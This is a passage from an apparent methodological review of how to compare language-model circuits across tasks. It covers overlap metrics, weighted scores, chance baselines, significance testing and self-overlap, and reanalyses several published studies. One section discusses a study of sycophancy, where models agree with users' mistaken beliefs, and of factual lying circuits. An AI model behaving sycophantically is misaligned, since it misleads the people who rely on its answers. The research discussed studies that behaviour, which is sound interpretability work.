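Circuit sizes depend partly on a cutoff. Bertolazzi and colleagues built each circuit from the edges shared by enough of the circuits for their eight prompt templates. For Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the circuit for mistakes in the calculation included edges found for at least five templates, while the circuit for mistakes in the answer included only edges found for all eight. The calculation circuits for single templates were, on average, between two and three times as large as the answer circuits. After the cutoffs were applied, the ratio was almost five, which lowered the highest possible IoU.

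Comparing circuits position by position also requires a way to combine the results. Suppose two circuits each have one edge at the first position, the same one in both. At the second position, they share 10 of the 100 edges that appear in at least one of them. Averaging the two IoUs gives (1 + 0.1)/2 = 0.55, but adding up the counts before dividing gives 11/101, or 0.11. The reported IoUs for three of the models match the second method. For Phi-3-Mini, the counts give 235/340 = 0.69 instead of the reported 0.80, so the reported figure is either an error or the result of a different calculation.

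### Comparing the top of two rankings

Attribution methods score every edge, so researchers can also compare two rankings directly. Hanna and colleagues take the top $n$ edges of rankings $X$ and $Y$ and compute

$$\frac{\lvert X_{1:n} \cap Y_{1:n} \rvert}{n}$$

This formula was used to compare attribution methods on one task, but it works equally well for comparing two tasks. Because both lists have the same length, the score is also the Dice score, the IoM and the recall in each direction. If the score is $o$, the IoU is $o/(2-o)$.

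This score takes the same number of top-ranked edges from each task and measures how much they overlap. This removes the effect of unequal circuit sizes but ignores how many edges each task needs. If one task needs only 50 edges, its top 300 include 250 that contribute little, and these can raise or lower the overlap for reasons unrelated to the task.

The top-200 overlap for the first pair of circuits in the worked example depends heavily on the rankings. Suppose each circuit consists of its task's highest-scoring edges. The overlap is 1 if A's 200 edges are also the top 200 for B's task, and 0 if they rank from 801st to 1,000th for B's task. The circuit sizes, the intersection and the IoU are the same in both cases.

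The overlap at a single value of $n$ is therefore weak evidence for a claim, and computing it at many values takes little extra work. Hanna and colleagues computed the overlap for every $n$ from 1 to 400, and *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* plots IoU against the number of edges to compare three discovery methods.

Short lists also make the score move in large steps. With ten heads in each list, the lowest IoU above zero is 1/19, or 0.053. In one test, Sheng and Fu report a mean top-ten head IoU of 0.005848 over nine tasks. This is 1/19 divided by nine, so the lists shared one head on one task and none on the other eight. The six decimal places suggest much more precision than the data contain.

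Rank correlation compares the complete rankings, so it doesn't require choosing $n$. Kendall's version counts the pairs of edges that both rankings put in the same order, subtracts the number they put in opposite orders, and divides by the total number of pairs. It therefore runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones.

Hanna and colleagues consider this correlation a flawed measure for circuits because most edges hardly matter. GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges form about 528 million pairs, and in 97.6% of them neither edge is in the top 400. The correlation would therefore mostly measure whether the edges that neither task uses fall in the same order for both tasks.

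Summing scores over larger parts of the model can hide differences too. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* also compares the share of attribution in each layer, and finds that the low and high anchors act at nearly identical depths, even though a third of the edges in each circuit differ.

### Scores that use attribution weights

IoU, Dice, IoM and recall are binary scores. They count only whether an edge is in a circuit, so a crucial edge and a marginal one have the same weight. Suppose a circuit has 100 edges, one with an attribution score of 10 and 99 with a score of 0.1. Removing any one edge leaves a circuit with an IoU of 0.99 with the original, but removing the strongest may stop the circuit from working. In GPT-2 small, the edge from the input embeddings to the first MLP block is often such a crucial edge, and Hanna and colleagues give it as an example of why circuits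 with similar overlap can behave so differently.

A binary score also ignores the sign of each edge's effect. When researchers select edges by absolute score, an edge that raises the metric on one task and lowers it on another counts as common to both. Sheng and Fu mention the same risk for their ranking of individual weights.

Weighted Jaccard is the simplest alternative. If $w_A(e)$ and $w_B(e)$ are the weights of edge $e$ in the two circuits, it is

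$$J_w = \frac{\sum_e \min\{w_A(e),\, w_B(e)\}}{\sum_e \max\{w_A(e),\, w_B(e)\}}$$

where the sums run over all edges in either circuit. If every edge in a circuit has a weight of 1 and every other edge has a weight of 0, this is ordinary IoU. In the 100-edge example, removing the strongest edge gives a weighted Jaccard of 9.9/19.9, or about 0.50, while removing a weak one gives 0.995.

Three choices affect the result:

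- **Edges outside a circuit.** Setting their weight to zero keeps the sharp cutoff, so an edge just above the line in one task and just below it in the other still counts as a large difference. Using the edge's actual score softens this.
- **Negative weights.** These can push the score outside the range from 0 to 1. Absolute values prevent this but lose the sign again.
- **Scale.** A difference in logits, the metric for IOI, can be far larger than a difference in probabilities, the metric for agreement. If two circuits have the same edges in the same proportions but one has weights ten times larger, their weighted Jaccard is 0.1. Dividing each circuit's weights by their total brings it to 1.

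Hanna and colleagues suggested another option, a weighted graph edit distance, but did not try it. Graph edit distance counts the changes needed to turn one graph into another. In its basic form, for graphs whose nodes have fixed identities, it is the number of nodes and edges that appear in only one of the two graphs. The textbook *Algebraic Topology for Data Scientists* (2023) describes a weighted version that adds a term for the difference in weight on each edge the graphs share.

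That version would not solve the problem for circuits. The weights affect only the common edges, so an edge missing from one circuit adds the same amount to the distance whether it is crucial or marginal. A distance for circuits would have to weight the missing edges too. The textbook also reports that its author got better results without the weights, even for weighted graphs, though he mainly used the measure to detect changes in networks.

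Weighted comparisons of whole circuits are rare. Lei and colleagues appear to be the only researchers so far to have used them to compare different tasks, namely their patterns of propositional logic. The first of their three distances is 1 minus the weighted Jaccard. The second, which they call edit distance, is

$$\frac{\sum_e \lvert w_A(e) - w_B(e) \rvert}{\sum_e \max\{w_A(e),\, w_B(e)\}}$$

This formula penalizes missing edges by weight. But the absolute difference between two numbers is the larger minus the smaller, so the formula also reduces to 1 minus the weighted Jaccard. The two distances are therefore identical, apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and the finding that closer circuits interfere more rests on two separate measures instead of three.

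The third measure is optimal-transport distance. It treats each circuit's edge weights as amounts that add up to 1, and finds the least movement needed to turn one circuit's weights into the other's. Moving weight to a similar edge counts for less than moving it to a distant one, so two circuits can be close without sharing any edges. This could help where two tasks use different heads for the same job. The result depends on how the distance between edges is defined, which Lei and colleagues suggest basing on properties such as the layer, the head and the type of edge. Distance between layers has a clear meaning, but heads within a layer are numbered arbitrarily, so there would be no reason to treat head 3 as closer to head 4 than to head 11.

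Lei and colleagues also used cosine similarity, which multiplies the two tasks' scores edge by edge, adds up the products and divides the sum by the product of the two score vectors' lengths. It needs no cutoff and is unaffected by scale, but a few very large scores can dominate it. They trained Qwen-2.5-3B to lower this similarity between different inference patterns and raise it within each pattern. Edits to one pattern then disturbed the others less. This is better evidence than a correlation, although the training also included terms that protect the model's existing predictions, which may account for part of the improvement. None of their measures is a plain IoU, so it is unclear whether weighting edges predicts interference better than counting them.

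Some comparisons use weights only for the edges that two circuits share. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares how the EAP-IG scores of shared edges are spread over five token positions. The circuits were found with ACDC, a method that tests edges one at a time and removes those with little effect. The average cosine similarity was at least 0.978 in all five Pythia models tested, even for circuits from different bands of inputs. This indicates that the shared edges act at much the same positions. The similarity does not measure how many edges the circuits share, so it can supplement an IoU but cannot replace one.

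A weighted score can be misleading if its weights are inaccurate. With EAP's scores for the agreement task, a weighted Jaccard would have given little weight to the edge from the input embeddings to the first MLP block, even though that edge is vital. EAP-IG scores are a safer choice, and activation patching is safer still when it is practical to patch the edges in both circuits one by one.

### What to report

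A published comparison should give the size of each circuit after pruning, the number of units they share, the IoU and one directed recall. The two sizes and the shared count are enough to calculate every binary score and the highest possible IoU. For Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a full report could read, "Of the 53 edges in the answer circuit, 49 (92%) are also among the 245 edges in the calculation circuit. The IoU is 0.20, and the highest value possible for these sizes is 0.22."

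If a paper gives the IoU and both sizes but leaves out the intersection, a reader can recover it:

$$\lvert A \cap B \rvert = \frac{J\,(\lvert A \rvert + \lvert B \rvert)}{1 + J}$$

If two circuits have 200 and 1,000 edges and an IoU of 0.2, they share 200 edges, so the smaller circuit lies entirely inside the larger one. Working this out requires the circuit sizes as well as the IoU.

Top-n curves and weighted scores require the attribution score of every edge. Hanna and colleagues encourage researchers to publish these scores with their circuits. Publishing them would also let others repeat the comparison at a different cutoff.

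## How much overlap chance alone would give

An IoU of 0.25 can be strong evidence that two tasks share machinery, or it can be what two random circuits would produce, depending mostly on how much of the model each circuit takes up. To tell which, researchers need a null model, a rule for drawing random circuits that shows how much overlap to expect when the tasks are unrelated.

### Two random circuits of known size

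Suppose a model has $N$ units and two circuits hold $n$ and $m$ of them. If the second circuit is a random draw, each unit of the first has a probability of $m/N$ of being in it as well. Adding this up over the $n$ units gives the expected number of shared units:

$$E = \frac{nm}{N}$$

If both circuits hold the same fraction $p$ of the model, they share $p^2N$ units on average, and their union has $(2p - p^2)N$. Dividing one by the other gives an expected IoU of about

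$$\frac{p}{2-p}$$

| Fraction of the model in each circuit | 1% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected IoU | 0.005 | 0.026 | 0.053 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.33 |

For unequal fractions $p$ and $q$ the formula becomes $pq/(p+q-pq)$. (Strictly, the average of a ratio differs a little from the ratio of the averages, but for circuits of any realistic size the gap is negligible.)

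The average IoUs of 0.30 to 0.66 in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, for circuits made of the top 5% of edges, are more than ten times the chance value of 0.026. The comparison is less clear for the string-editing circuits in *Circuit Compositions*, where most pairs had IoUs of 0.20 to 0.30. Two random circuits would have an IoU of 0.07 if both were the size of the smallest of these circuits, and 0.24 if both were the size of the largest. Some of the reported overlaps may be no higher than chance.

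In the formula, $N$ should be the number of units that the method could have selected. In GPT-2 small, merging each head's query, key and value edges leaves about a third as many edges to choose from, which nearly triples the expected overlap between two circuits of a given size. Choosing $N$ is harder for sparse-autoencoder features, because most of them are inactive on any given prompt. In Gemma 2 2B, Li and Subramani found that only about 10,700 to 31,100 of the 425,984 features received a nonzero score on a typical example. Two random circuits of 200 features would share 0.09 features on average if every feature were a candidate, but 2 if there were only 20,000 candidates. For an ablation control, Li and Subramani drew random features only from those that had a score on at least one example, and random circuits used to estimate chance overlap should be drawn the same way.

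### The hypergeometric test

The expected value gives the average, but random circuits will sometimes share more. When units come from a pool without replacement, the number of shared units $X$ follows the hypergeometric distribution:

$$P(X = k) = \frac{\binom{m}{k}\binom{N-m}{n-k}}{\binom{N}{n}}$$

The numerator counts the ways to choose a first circuit that has $k$ units inside the second circuit and $n-k$ outside it. The denominator counts all possible first circuits. Summing these probabilities from the observed overlap upwards gives the p-value, the chance of sharing at least that many units.

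Here is the test for two pairs of circuits in GPT-2 small. The sizes are illustrative.

| | Two circuits of 300 edges | Two circuits of 60 nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Units in the model | 32,491 | 156 |
| Expected number shared | 2.8 | 23.1 |
| Expected IoU | 0.005 | 0.24 |
| Standard deviation of the number shared | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| Fewest shared units that give p < 0.01 | 8 | 31 |
| IoU at that point | 0.014 | 0.35 |

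Hanna and colleagues used this test on their nine tasks, at a threshold of 0.01, for both nodes and edges. Their edge IoUs were often between 0.05 and 0.15. Two 300-edge circuits with an IoU of 0.05 share about 29 edges, ten times the number expected by chance. Their lowest node IoU, 0.25, was higher, but two random 60-node circuits would overlap by the same amount.

### Matching the type and layer of each unit

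The test assumes that every unit is equally likely to enter a circuit. But discovery methods select some layers and component types more often than others on almost any task, so the circuits for two unrelated tasks can easily overlap more than a uniform null would predict.

If two circuits each have 24 of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads, a uniform null predicts that they share 4 heads on average, for an IoU of 0.09. If the method only picks heads from the last four layers, which have 48 heads, random picks would share 12 on average, for an IoU of 0.33. A study that observed 12 shared heads would get a tiny p-value from the uniform test, even though the circuits overlap no more than their shared depth predicts.

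The remedy is to sort the units into groups, or strata, and draw the same number from each group as the real circuits have. If group $s$ contains $N_s$ units, of which the two circuits hold $n_s$ and $m_s$, the expected overlap is

$$E = \sum_s \frac{n_s m_s}{N_s}$$

The groups can be component types (heads and MLP blocks), layers, or both. To get a p-value, one can shuffle the unit labels within each group many times and count how often the shuffled circuits share at least as many units as the real ones. If this happens $b$ times in $R$ shuffles, the p-value is $(b+1)/(R+1)$. The smallest possible p-value is therefore $1/(R+1)$, or about 1 in 10,000 for 10,000 shuffles.

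A null that shuffles components within groups of the same type and layer can test the overlap in attention heads but not in MLP blocks. Each layer has only one MLP block, so each block is alone in its group and shuffling changes nothing. The null therefore predicts exactly the MLP overlap that the circuits already have.

A stricter null is also not necessarily better. Two tasks may both rely on late heads because they share a mechanism in late layers, and matching by layer treats that similarity as chance. A layer-matched test is therefore narrower than a uniform one, since it shows only whether two circuits share more heads than their depth alone would lead us to expect.

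For consensus circuits, the shuffling has to come after the consensus step. If each example's circuit were an independent random 10% of the model, almost no unit would appear in half of 1,000 circuits, and the random consensus circuits would be empty.

### Random circuits that are connected

Estimating chance overlap is more complicated for edges, because the edges left in a circuit after pruning form paths from the input to the logits. Every such circuit must include some edges out of the input embeddings and some into the logits, and there are few of either. GPT-2 small has 157 edges into the logits and 444 others out of the embeddings.

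Suppose two 300-edge circuits each have 15 edges into the logits, 60 out of the embeddings and 225 elsewhere. If the edges are drawn at random within each of these three groups, the expected overlap is $15^2/157 + 60^2/444 + 225^2/31{,}890$, or about 11 edges, compared with 2.8 under the uniform null. The counts of 15 and 60 are invented, but any connected circuit will have more edges into the logits and out of the embeddings than a uniform draw would give.

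Hubs increase the overlap expected by chance. The first MLP block of GPT-2 small can send edges to 408 places downstream. If two circuits each include 40 of these edges, chosen at random, they will share about 4 of them, which is more than the overlap expected between the whole circuits under the uniform null.

The simplest graph-aware null shuffles the attribution scores among the edges and reruns the same selection and pruning, which yields random circuits built by the same rules as the real ones. Pruning removes a different number of edges each time, so selection has to continue until the pruned random circuit is the same size as the real one. Shuffling only among edges that link the same types of component makes this null stricter.

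A second null keeps the degree of every node, meaning its numbers of incoming and outgoing edges. It starts from the real circuit and repeatedly swaps the endpoints of two edges. Each swap replaces an edge from $a$ to $b$ and an edge from $c$ to $d$ with edges from $a$ to $d$ and from $c$ to $b$, provided that both new edges exist in the model and neither is already in the circuit. After thousands of swaps, the circuit has the same nodes and the same hubs but different wiring. If the circuit was pruned, every node still has a parent and a child after each swap. Because signals in the model only travel forwards, every node therefore still lies on some path from the input to the logits.

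The swaps never change the nodes, so this null holds the node overlap fixed. It tests whether two circuits share more edges than expected from their common nodes and hubs, which is the evidence needed to claim common wiring. Neither graph-aware null is standard practice, and the hypergeometric test that Hanna and colleagues used for edges doesn't account for connectedness.

### Gemma 2 2B, where the circuits nearly had to overlap

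Matching by type can change a result completely, as with Li and Subramani's EAP-IG circuits in the Gemma 2 models. When each circuit contains the top 10% of components, a uniform null predicts an IoU of about 0.05, while the lowest they reported was 0.62.

But only 26 of the 234 components in Gemma 2 2B are MLP blocks, and they make up most of the circuits. In the average example, the Addition circuit has about 24 MLP blocks and hardly any attention heads, while the ARC Challenge circuit has 20 blocks and 4 heads. Since there are only 26 blocks to choose from, the two circuits must share at least 24 + 20 − 26 = 18. With 24 components in each circuit, the IoU is therefore at least 18/30, or 0.60, whatever the tasks are.

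That calculation is not in the paper, and it uses the average make-up of single-example circuits, whereas the reported IoUs compare consensus circuits. The sizes that Li and Subramani list for the consensus circuits imply about 24 blocks and no heads for Addition, and 19 blocks and 4 heads for ARC Challenge. These two circuits can share 17, 18 or 19 components, which gives an IoU of 0.57, 0.62 or 0.68. If the blocks were chosen at random, the circuits would share 17 of them in 53% of draws, 18 in 41% and 19 in 6%, so even the highest possible overlap would not be significant at the 5% level.

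Chance alone does not explain the top of the reported range, where the circuits for Boolean Logic and IOI are identical. Each has about 21 blocks and one head. Random circuits with that make-up would have an average IoU of 0.63 and would match exactly less than once in ten million draws. So the two tasks do select the same blocks, and the type of component cannot account for all of the overlap.

For each task in the base model, the same comparison uses the average number of components that the task's circuit shares with the other five circuits. The expected values below are again calculated from the listed sizes, with heads and MLP blocks matched separately.

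| Task | Top 5%: shared | Top 5%: expected | Top 10%: shared | Top 10%: expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 4 | 4.7 | 20 | 19.6 |
| ARC Challenge | 8 | 4.7 | 19 | 16.2 |
| ARC Easy | 8 | 4.7 | 20 | 18.3 |
| Boolean Logic | 9 | 5.1 | 20 | 17.6 |
| IOI | 6 | 4.2 | 20 | 17.6 |
| CopyColors | 8 | 4.7 | 21 | 18.9 |

At the 10% cutoff, all six tasks look alike because almost every MLP block is in every circuit, and chance accounts for about 18 of the 20 components that a typical pair shares. The 5% circuits also consist entirely of MLP blocks, but each contains only 10 to 12 of the 26, so differences between tasks can show up. At this cutoff, addition shares no more blocks with the other tasks than chance would give, while most of the others share nearly twice as many as expected.

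Llama 3.2 3B has a better balance of heads and blocks. Its Addition circuit contains all 28 MLP blocks, so it automatically shares every block in any other task's circuit, about 18 on average. The circuits share 26 components on average, so about 8 of these are heads. Heads chosen at random would contribute fewer than 2, so only the shared heads are evidence of real overlap.

Li and Subramani use a random control that matches a circuit's size and its mix of heads and blocks, but only to judge the damage from ablation. They do not report what IoUs to expect by chance. In Gemma 2 2B, the control cannot match the real circuits because it must come from outside the circuit, and a circuit with 24 of the 26 blocks leaves only two to draw from.

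In the same model, by contrast, the CopyColors and Addition circuits share several times more neurons with other tasks' circuits than uniform chance would give, even though their IoUs are close to zero. CopyColors shares an average of 200 neurons with another task's circuit, for an IoU of about 0.025, while randomly chosen neurons would give 35 shared neurons and an IoU of 0.004. Addition shares 25 neurons, compared with 9 expected by chance. A null that matched neurons by layer would probably shrink the excess.

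### Parameter masks in GPT-2

In an early study, *Understanding Language Model Circuits through Knowledge Editing*, Ge, Rudzicz and Zhu (2024) reported a random baseline next to their overlaps. They worked with single parameters of GPT-2, a much finer unit than heads or neurons. For each task, they trained a mask that kept 5% of the parameters while preserving the model's answers. The tasks included judging statements such as "A cat is a kind of animal", several tests of agreement between determiners and nouns, and questions about traits such as risk aversion.

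The masks for different tasks shared between 13 and 18% of their parameters. A mask shared 5% with a random one, and this baseline deviated by less than 0.03 percentage points because a mask that keeps 5% of the parameters contains millions of them. The IoU between tasks was about 0.07 to 0.10, compared with 0.026 by chance. Ge and colleagues also trained masks that kept half of the parameters. These overlapped by 58 to 61%, compared with 50% by chance.

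An uneven mix of parameter types, which the uniform baseline does not account for, explained much of the overlap in Gemma but explains little of the excess in GPT-2. Ge and colleagues did find a strong bias towards LayerNorm, the small rescaling steps between a transformer's larger components. Their 5% masks seem to include 37% of the LayerNorm parameters but only 4 to 5% of those in attention and MLP layers. But LayerNorm accounts for only about 38,000 of GPT-2's 124 million parameters, so even if a mask included all of them, they would make up less than 1% of it.

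So the excess is probably real, but it may not reflect anything about the tasks. The masks for two nearly identical grammar tests did not reliably overlap more than those for unrelated tasks, and the overlap for every pair fell within the same narrow range. All the masks could favour parameters that matter to GPT-2 in general, or that the training procedure tends to keep. Masks trained on randomly shuffled labels would have been a more informative baseline than random masks.

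### Sycophancy and lying

A more recent study, Pandey's *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026), used both a uniform and a layer-matched null. It examined sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with a user's mistaken belief. In one set of prompts, a user proposes a right or wrong answer to a trivia question and asks whether it is correct. In a second set, on different questions, the model must say whether a statement is true or false. Pandey calls the second task factual lying, although the model only has to judge the statement.

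Pandey scores each attention head by the size of the difference between what it writes to the residual stream on wrong answers and on right ones. In a model with $N$ heads, Pandey keeps the top $\sqrt{N}$ for each task, rounded up, so that two tasks would always share about one head by chance. Across twelve models from five developers, the two tasks shared between 40% and 87% of their top heads, with a median of 67%. The hypergeometric test gave $p < 0.001$ for every model.

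Pandey then shuffled the heads within each layer 10,000 times. The real overlap remained significant at p < 0.0001 in all eight models tested, so the two tasks' use of the same layers doesn't fully explain it. Phi-4, the model with the lowest overlap, was not among the eight.

The layer-matched result is reported only as a p-value, which doesn't show how much of the overlap is explained by depth. In Gemma 2 2B, 13 of the top 15 heads were the same for both tasks, 12 times the 1.08 expected if heads were drawn uniformly. If the top heads for both tasks all came from the same four layers, which have 32 heads in total, chance would give about 7 shared heads, and 13 would be less than twice the expected number. The probability of sharing 13 or more would still be just below 1 in 10,000. The published p-value therefore fits both this case and one in which depth explains almost nothing. The average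 overlap of the shuffled circuits would have shown how much depth explains, but it wasn't reported.

Control tasks give a better baseline than chance. Pandey found that unrelated tasks, such as judging sentiment or topic, overlapped at 4 to 7 times the chance level. In Gemma 2 2B, a control for the true-or-false task that involved no judgement of correctness still shared 5 of its top 15 heads with sycophancy. The hypergeometric test gives this overlap a p-value of about 0.002, so two tasks chosen to be unrelated would count as significantly related. The gap between 13 shared heads and the control's 5 is therefore much better evidence than the gap between 13 and the 1 expected by chance.

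### Significance and size of effect

A p-value is the probability that chance alone would give an overlap at least as large as the one observed, and with thousands of units even a small overlap is unlikely by chance. The 300-edge circuits in GPT-2 small would need to share only 8 edges for the overlap to be significant at 0.01, although each would have 292 edges that the other lacks. In Pandey's study of Llama 3.1 8B, the two tasks shared only 3 of their top 15 heads when activation patching replaced the simpler score, but the p-value was still 0.001.

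The ratio of observed to expected overlap is just as easy to misread. For two circuits of equal size, it cannot exceed $1/p$, where $p$ is the fraction of the model in each. The maximum is therefore 2 for masks with half of the parameters and 20 for masks with 5%. With Pandey's choice of the top $\sqrt{N}$ heads, the maximum is about $\sqrt{N}$, so it grows with the number of heads. Phi-4 has a higher ratio than Gemma 2 2B (16 compared with 12), even though it shares only 40% of its top heads and Gemma shares 87%. Pandey points out this inflation and therefore reports the shared fraction.

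The ratio grows even faster with three tasks, because three random sets have almost nothing in common. Their expected overlap is $nml/N^2$, where $l$ is the size of the third circuit. Pandey reports that sycophancy, factual lying and agreement with opinions share heads at 51 to 1,755 times the chance level. The lowest figure, for Gemma 2 2B, corresponds to an overlap of four heads.

The ratio of observed to chance overlap also depends on the total number of features. Sycophancy and lying shared 38 of their top 100 features in one layer of Gemma 2 9B and 41 in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B. These overlaps are almost the same, but they were 62 and 269 times the overlap expected by chance, because the Llama autoencoder had four times as many features.

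A fairer measure is the share of the possible excess that two circuits reach:

$$\frac{k - E}{\min(n, m) - E}$$

Here $k$ is the number of shared units and $E$ is the number expected under the chosen null. The score is 0 at chance and 1 when the smaller circuit lies entirely inside the larger one. Under the uniform null, the score for sycophancy and lying is 0.86 in Gemma 2 2B, 0.79 in Llama 3.1 70B and 0.38 in Phi-4, in line with the fractions of heads the two circuits share. The GPT-2 masks score 0.08 to 0.14 at 5% of parameters and 0.16 to 0.22 at 50%. If $E$ is close to the maximum possible overlap, as for Addition and ARC Challenge in Gemma 2 2B, one shared unit more or less changes the score greatly, which suggests that the comparison is not very informative.

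### Testing many pairs

A study with nine tasks has 36 pairs of circuits. If it tests each pair at a threshold of 0.01, it has about a 30% chance of at least one false positive even if no tasks are related. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each pair would need a p-value below 0.00028. A permutation test then needs at least 3,600 shuffles per pair, because fewer cannot produce a p-value that small.

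The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It ranks the $M$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank $i$ at which the p-value is at most $iq/M$, and accepts that pair and every pair with a smaller p-value. This keeps the expected share of false positives among the accepted pairs to at most $q$, for instance 5%. Pandey applied it to 18 tests of what happens when the shared heads are altered, and 14 remained significant. The procedure's standard guarantee assumes that the tests are independent or positively related. Tests on pairs of circuits are not independent, because each task's circuit appears in several pairs, so an unusually large circuit can affect many results.

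The choice of null matters more than correcting for multiple tests. In Gemma 2 2B, the Addition and ARC Challenge circuits could not have shared fewer than 17 components, while the expected overlap under a uniform null is 2.4. The overlap would remain significant after any correction, even if the two tasks were unrelated.

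## How far a task's circuit overlaps with itself

A cross-task IoU should be compared with a ceiling as well as a chance level. The ceiling is the overlap between two circuits for the same task, which circuits for different tasks are unlikely to exceed, and it can be surprisingly low. Li and Subramani found an average IoU of 0.56 between the EAP-IG circuits of different tasks, counting heads and MLP blocks. The average was only 0.23 between the EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task, so switching methods changed the circuit more than switching tasks did.

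Self-overlap is the overlap between two circuits for the same task. Researchers can measure it by changing the sample, the wording or the method:

| What changes | How to measure it | Possible reasons for a low figure |
|---|---|---|
| The sample | Split or resample the dataset and find a circuit each time | Too few examples, or many scores close to the cutoff |
| The wording | Pose the same task in other templates | The model handles the templates differently |
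| The method or the corrupted prompt | Keep the clean prompts and change the rest | One method is inaccurate, or the two measure different things |

### New samples from the same dataset

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured self-overlap for EAP-IG circuits on IOI, subject–verb agreement and year completion. For each dataset, they drew 100 bootstrap samples of the same size as the dataset, with replacement, so some examples were repeated and others left out. They then computed the edge IoU between every pair of resulting circuits. They also tried newly generated datasets and paraphrased prompts.

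| Task | Model | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year completion | Llama 3.2 1B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Year completion | Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| IOI | GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| IOI | Llama 3.2 1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| IOI | Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Agreement | GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
| Agreement | Llama 3.2 1B | 0.66 | 0.80 | – |
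| Agreement | Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |
| Average | | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.80 |

Méloux and colleagues conclude that circuits are sensitive to sampling noise but somewhat more robust to changes in the prompts. But a new dataset also introduces sampling noise. Scores averaged over a bootstrap sample vary about as much as scores averaged over a new sample of the same size, so the first two columns should be similar. The bootstrap samples and new datasets probably differed in some other way, perhaps in size. In Llama 3.2 1B, the bootstrap circuits for IOI gave a different answer from the full model on 66% of examples, compared with 15% for the circuits from new datasets.

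Most of these circuits are also tiny. In a separate test that varied the settings on the same tasks, all but one of the EAP-IG circuits had 33 edges or fewer. The perfect agreement score in GPT-2 small seems to come from a single-edge circuit that the method found every time. The IOI circuits in the Llama models typically had about 7 edges. Two 7-edge circuits have an IoU of 0.40 if they share four edges and 0.75 if they share six, so each shared edge changes the score a lot.

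Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average IoU over at least 100 bootstrap samples is above 0.8. Only the agreement circuits in GPT-2 small pass. The threshold is also stricter for smaller circuits. Two 7-edge circuits that share six edges fail it, while two 1,000-edge circuits that share 900 pass.

Larger circuits are not necessarily more stable. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* uses the top 5% of edges, about 1,600 in GPT-2 small. Its circuits from two separate halves of the same data had an IoU of 0.58.

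Some of the instability comes from the model itself. When Méloux and colleagues scored the edges of GPT-2 small by exact patching, the standard deviation of an edge's score across examples was often close to half its mean. With EAP, it often exceeded the mean. Larger datasets reduce this noise. If the standard deviation equals the mean, the standard error of the average score is 10% of the mean with 100 examples and 2% with 2,500. Edges with scores very close to the cutoff will still move in and out of the circuit.

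### New wordings of the same task

The data-driven study is mainly about wording. It covers four tasks: IOI, addition, completing a repeated sequence of names, and entity binding, where the prompt lists which object is in which box and the model must name the object in a given box. The 32 variants of these tasks differ in complexity, syntax or vocabulary. For example, one IOI variant replaces the names with "Person X" and "Person Y", and eight entity-binding variants differ in which list item the question is about, from the first to the eighth.

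For each variant, the researchers used EAP-IG to find a circuit from 600 prompts and tested it on 200 others. They compared only variants of the same task that differ in one respect, which gave 136 pairs across GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

The paper presents the average IoUs of 0.30 to 0.66 between variants as evidence that a model can use several mechanisms for one task. Most of these figures are unremarkable compared with the self-overlap of 0.58. The median IoU was 0.54 for pairs whose circuits worked on each other's prompts and 0.55 for pairs where only one circuit did, so changing the wording reduced overlap only slightly more than changing the sample of prompts. The true gap between self-overlap and overlap across variants may be wider, because self-overlap was measured on circuits found from half the prompts, and circuits found from less data are noisier.

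The study also tested whether a circuit found on variant $i$ works on variant $j$. If $f(C, D)$ is the faithfulness of circuit $C$ on test set $D$, the shortfall is

$$\Delta_{i \to j} = f(C_j, D_j) - f(C_i, D_j)$$

The transfer fails if the shortfall is larger than a noise floor. To set the floor, the researchers resampled the test prompts twice, recorded the difference in faithfulness, and took the 95th percentile of 2,000 such differences. The median floor was 5.6 percentage points.

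Both circuits transferred in 43 pairs, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7. Entity binding accounts for 101 of the 136 pairs, so the totals mostly reflect that task. When only one circuit transfers, the difference can be large. On prompts about the eighth item, Qwen's circuit for that position had a faithfulness of 0.93, while its circuit for the first item had 0.27. The eighth-item circuit transferred to first-item prompts with no shortfall.

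The seven pairs that failed in both directions had IoUs of 0.30 to 0.48, and the paper presents them as its best evidence of separate mechanisms. Three are weak cases because, in each, one of the two transferred circuits still had a faithfulness above 0.9. In one of these, the transferred circuit scored 0.96 and counted as a failure only because the variant's own circuit scored 1.08. The most convincing case is the change from names to letters in IOI, where transfer failed in both directions in all three models, with faithfulness between 0.56 and 0.79.

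The noise floor is probably too low because it accounts for the choice of test prompts but not the choice of the 600 prompts used to find each circuit. A second circuit for the same variant, found with a different 600 prompts, might also fall short.

Circuits with low overlap could still transfer between variants of a task. In Llama, the circuits for adding two numbers and adding three numbers had an IoU of only 0.36, but each was exactly as faithful on the other variant as the circuit found for that variant.

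### Grouping examples before finding circuits

The researchers also showed that a circuit that looks like one mechanism can contain two. In GPT-2 small, the sequence-completion circuit had a faithfulness of −0.47 on IOI, and the IOI circuit had a faithfulness of 0.24 on sequence completion. A circuit found on an equal mixture of the two tasks had a faithfulness of 0.63 on both. Of its edges, 27% were in both single-task circuits, 39% were only in the IOI circuit, 32% were only in the sequence-completion circuit, and 2% were in neither.

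High self-overlap does not prove that a task uses a single mechanism. Two random halves of a mixed dataset contain the same mixture, so their circuits can overlap heavily even if no single example uses the whole circuit.

The proposed remedy is to group the examples before finding circuits. The version tested, DCD-Cluster, marks the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of each example's total attribution score. It compresses these patterns to 20 dimensions, groups the examples with k-means clustering, and finds a separate circuit for each group.

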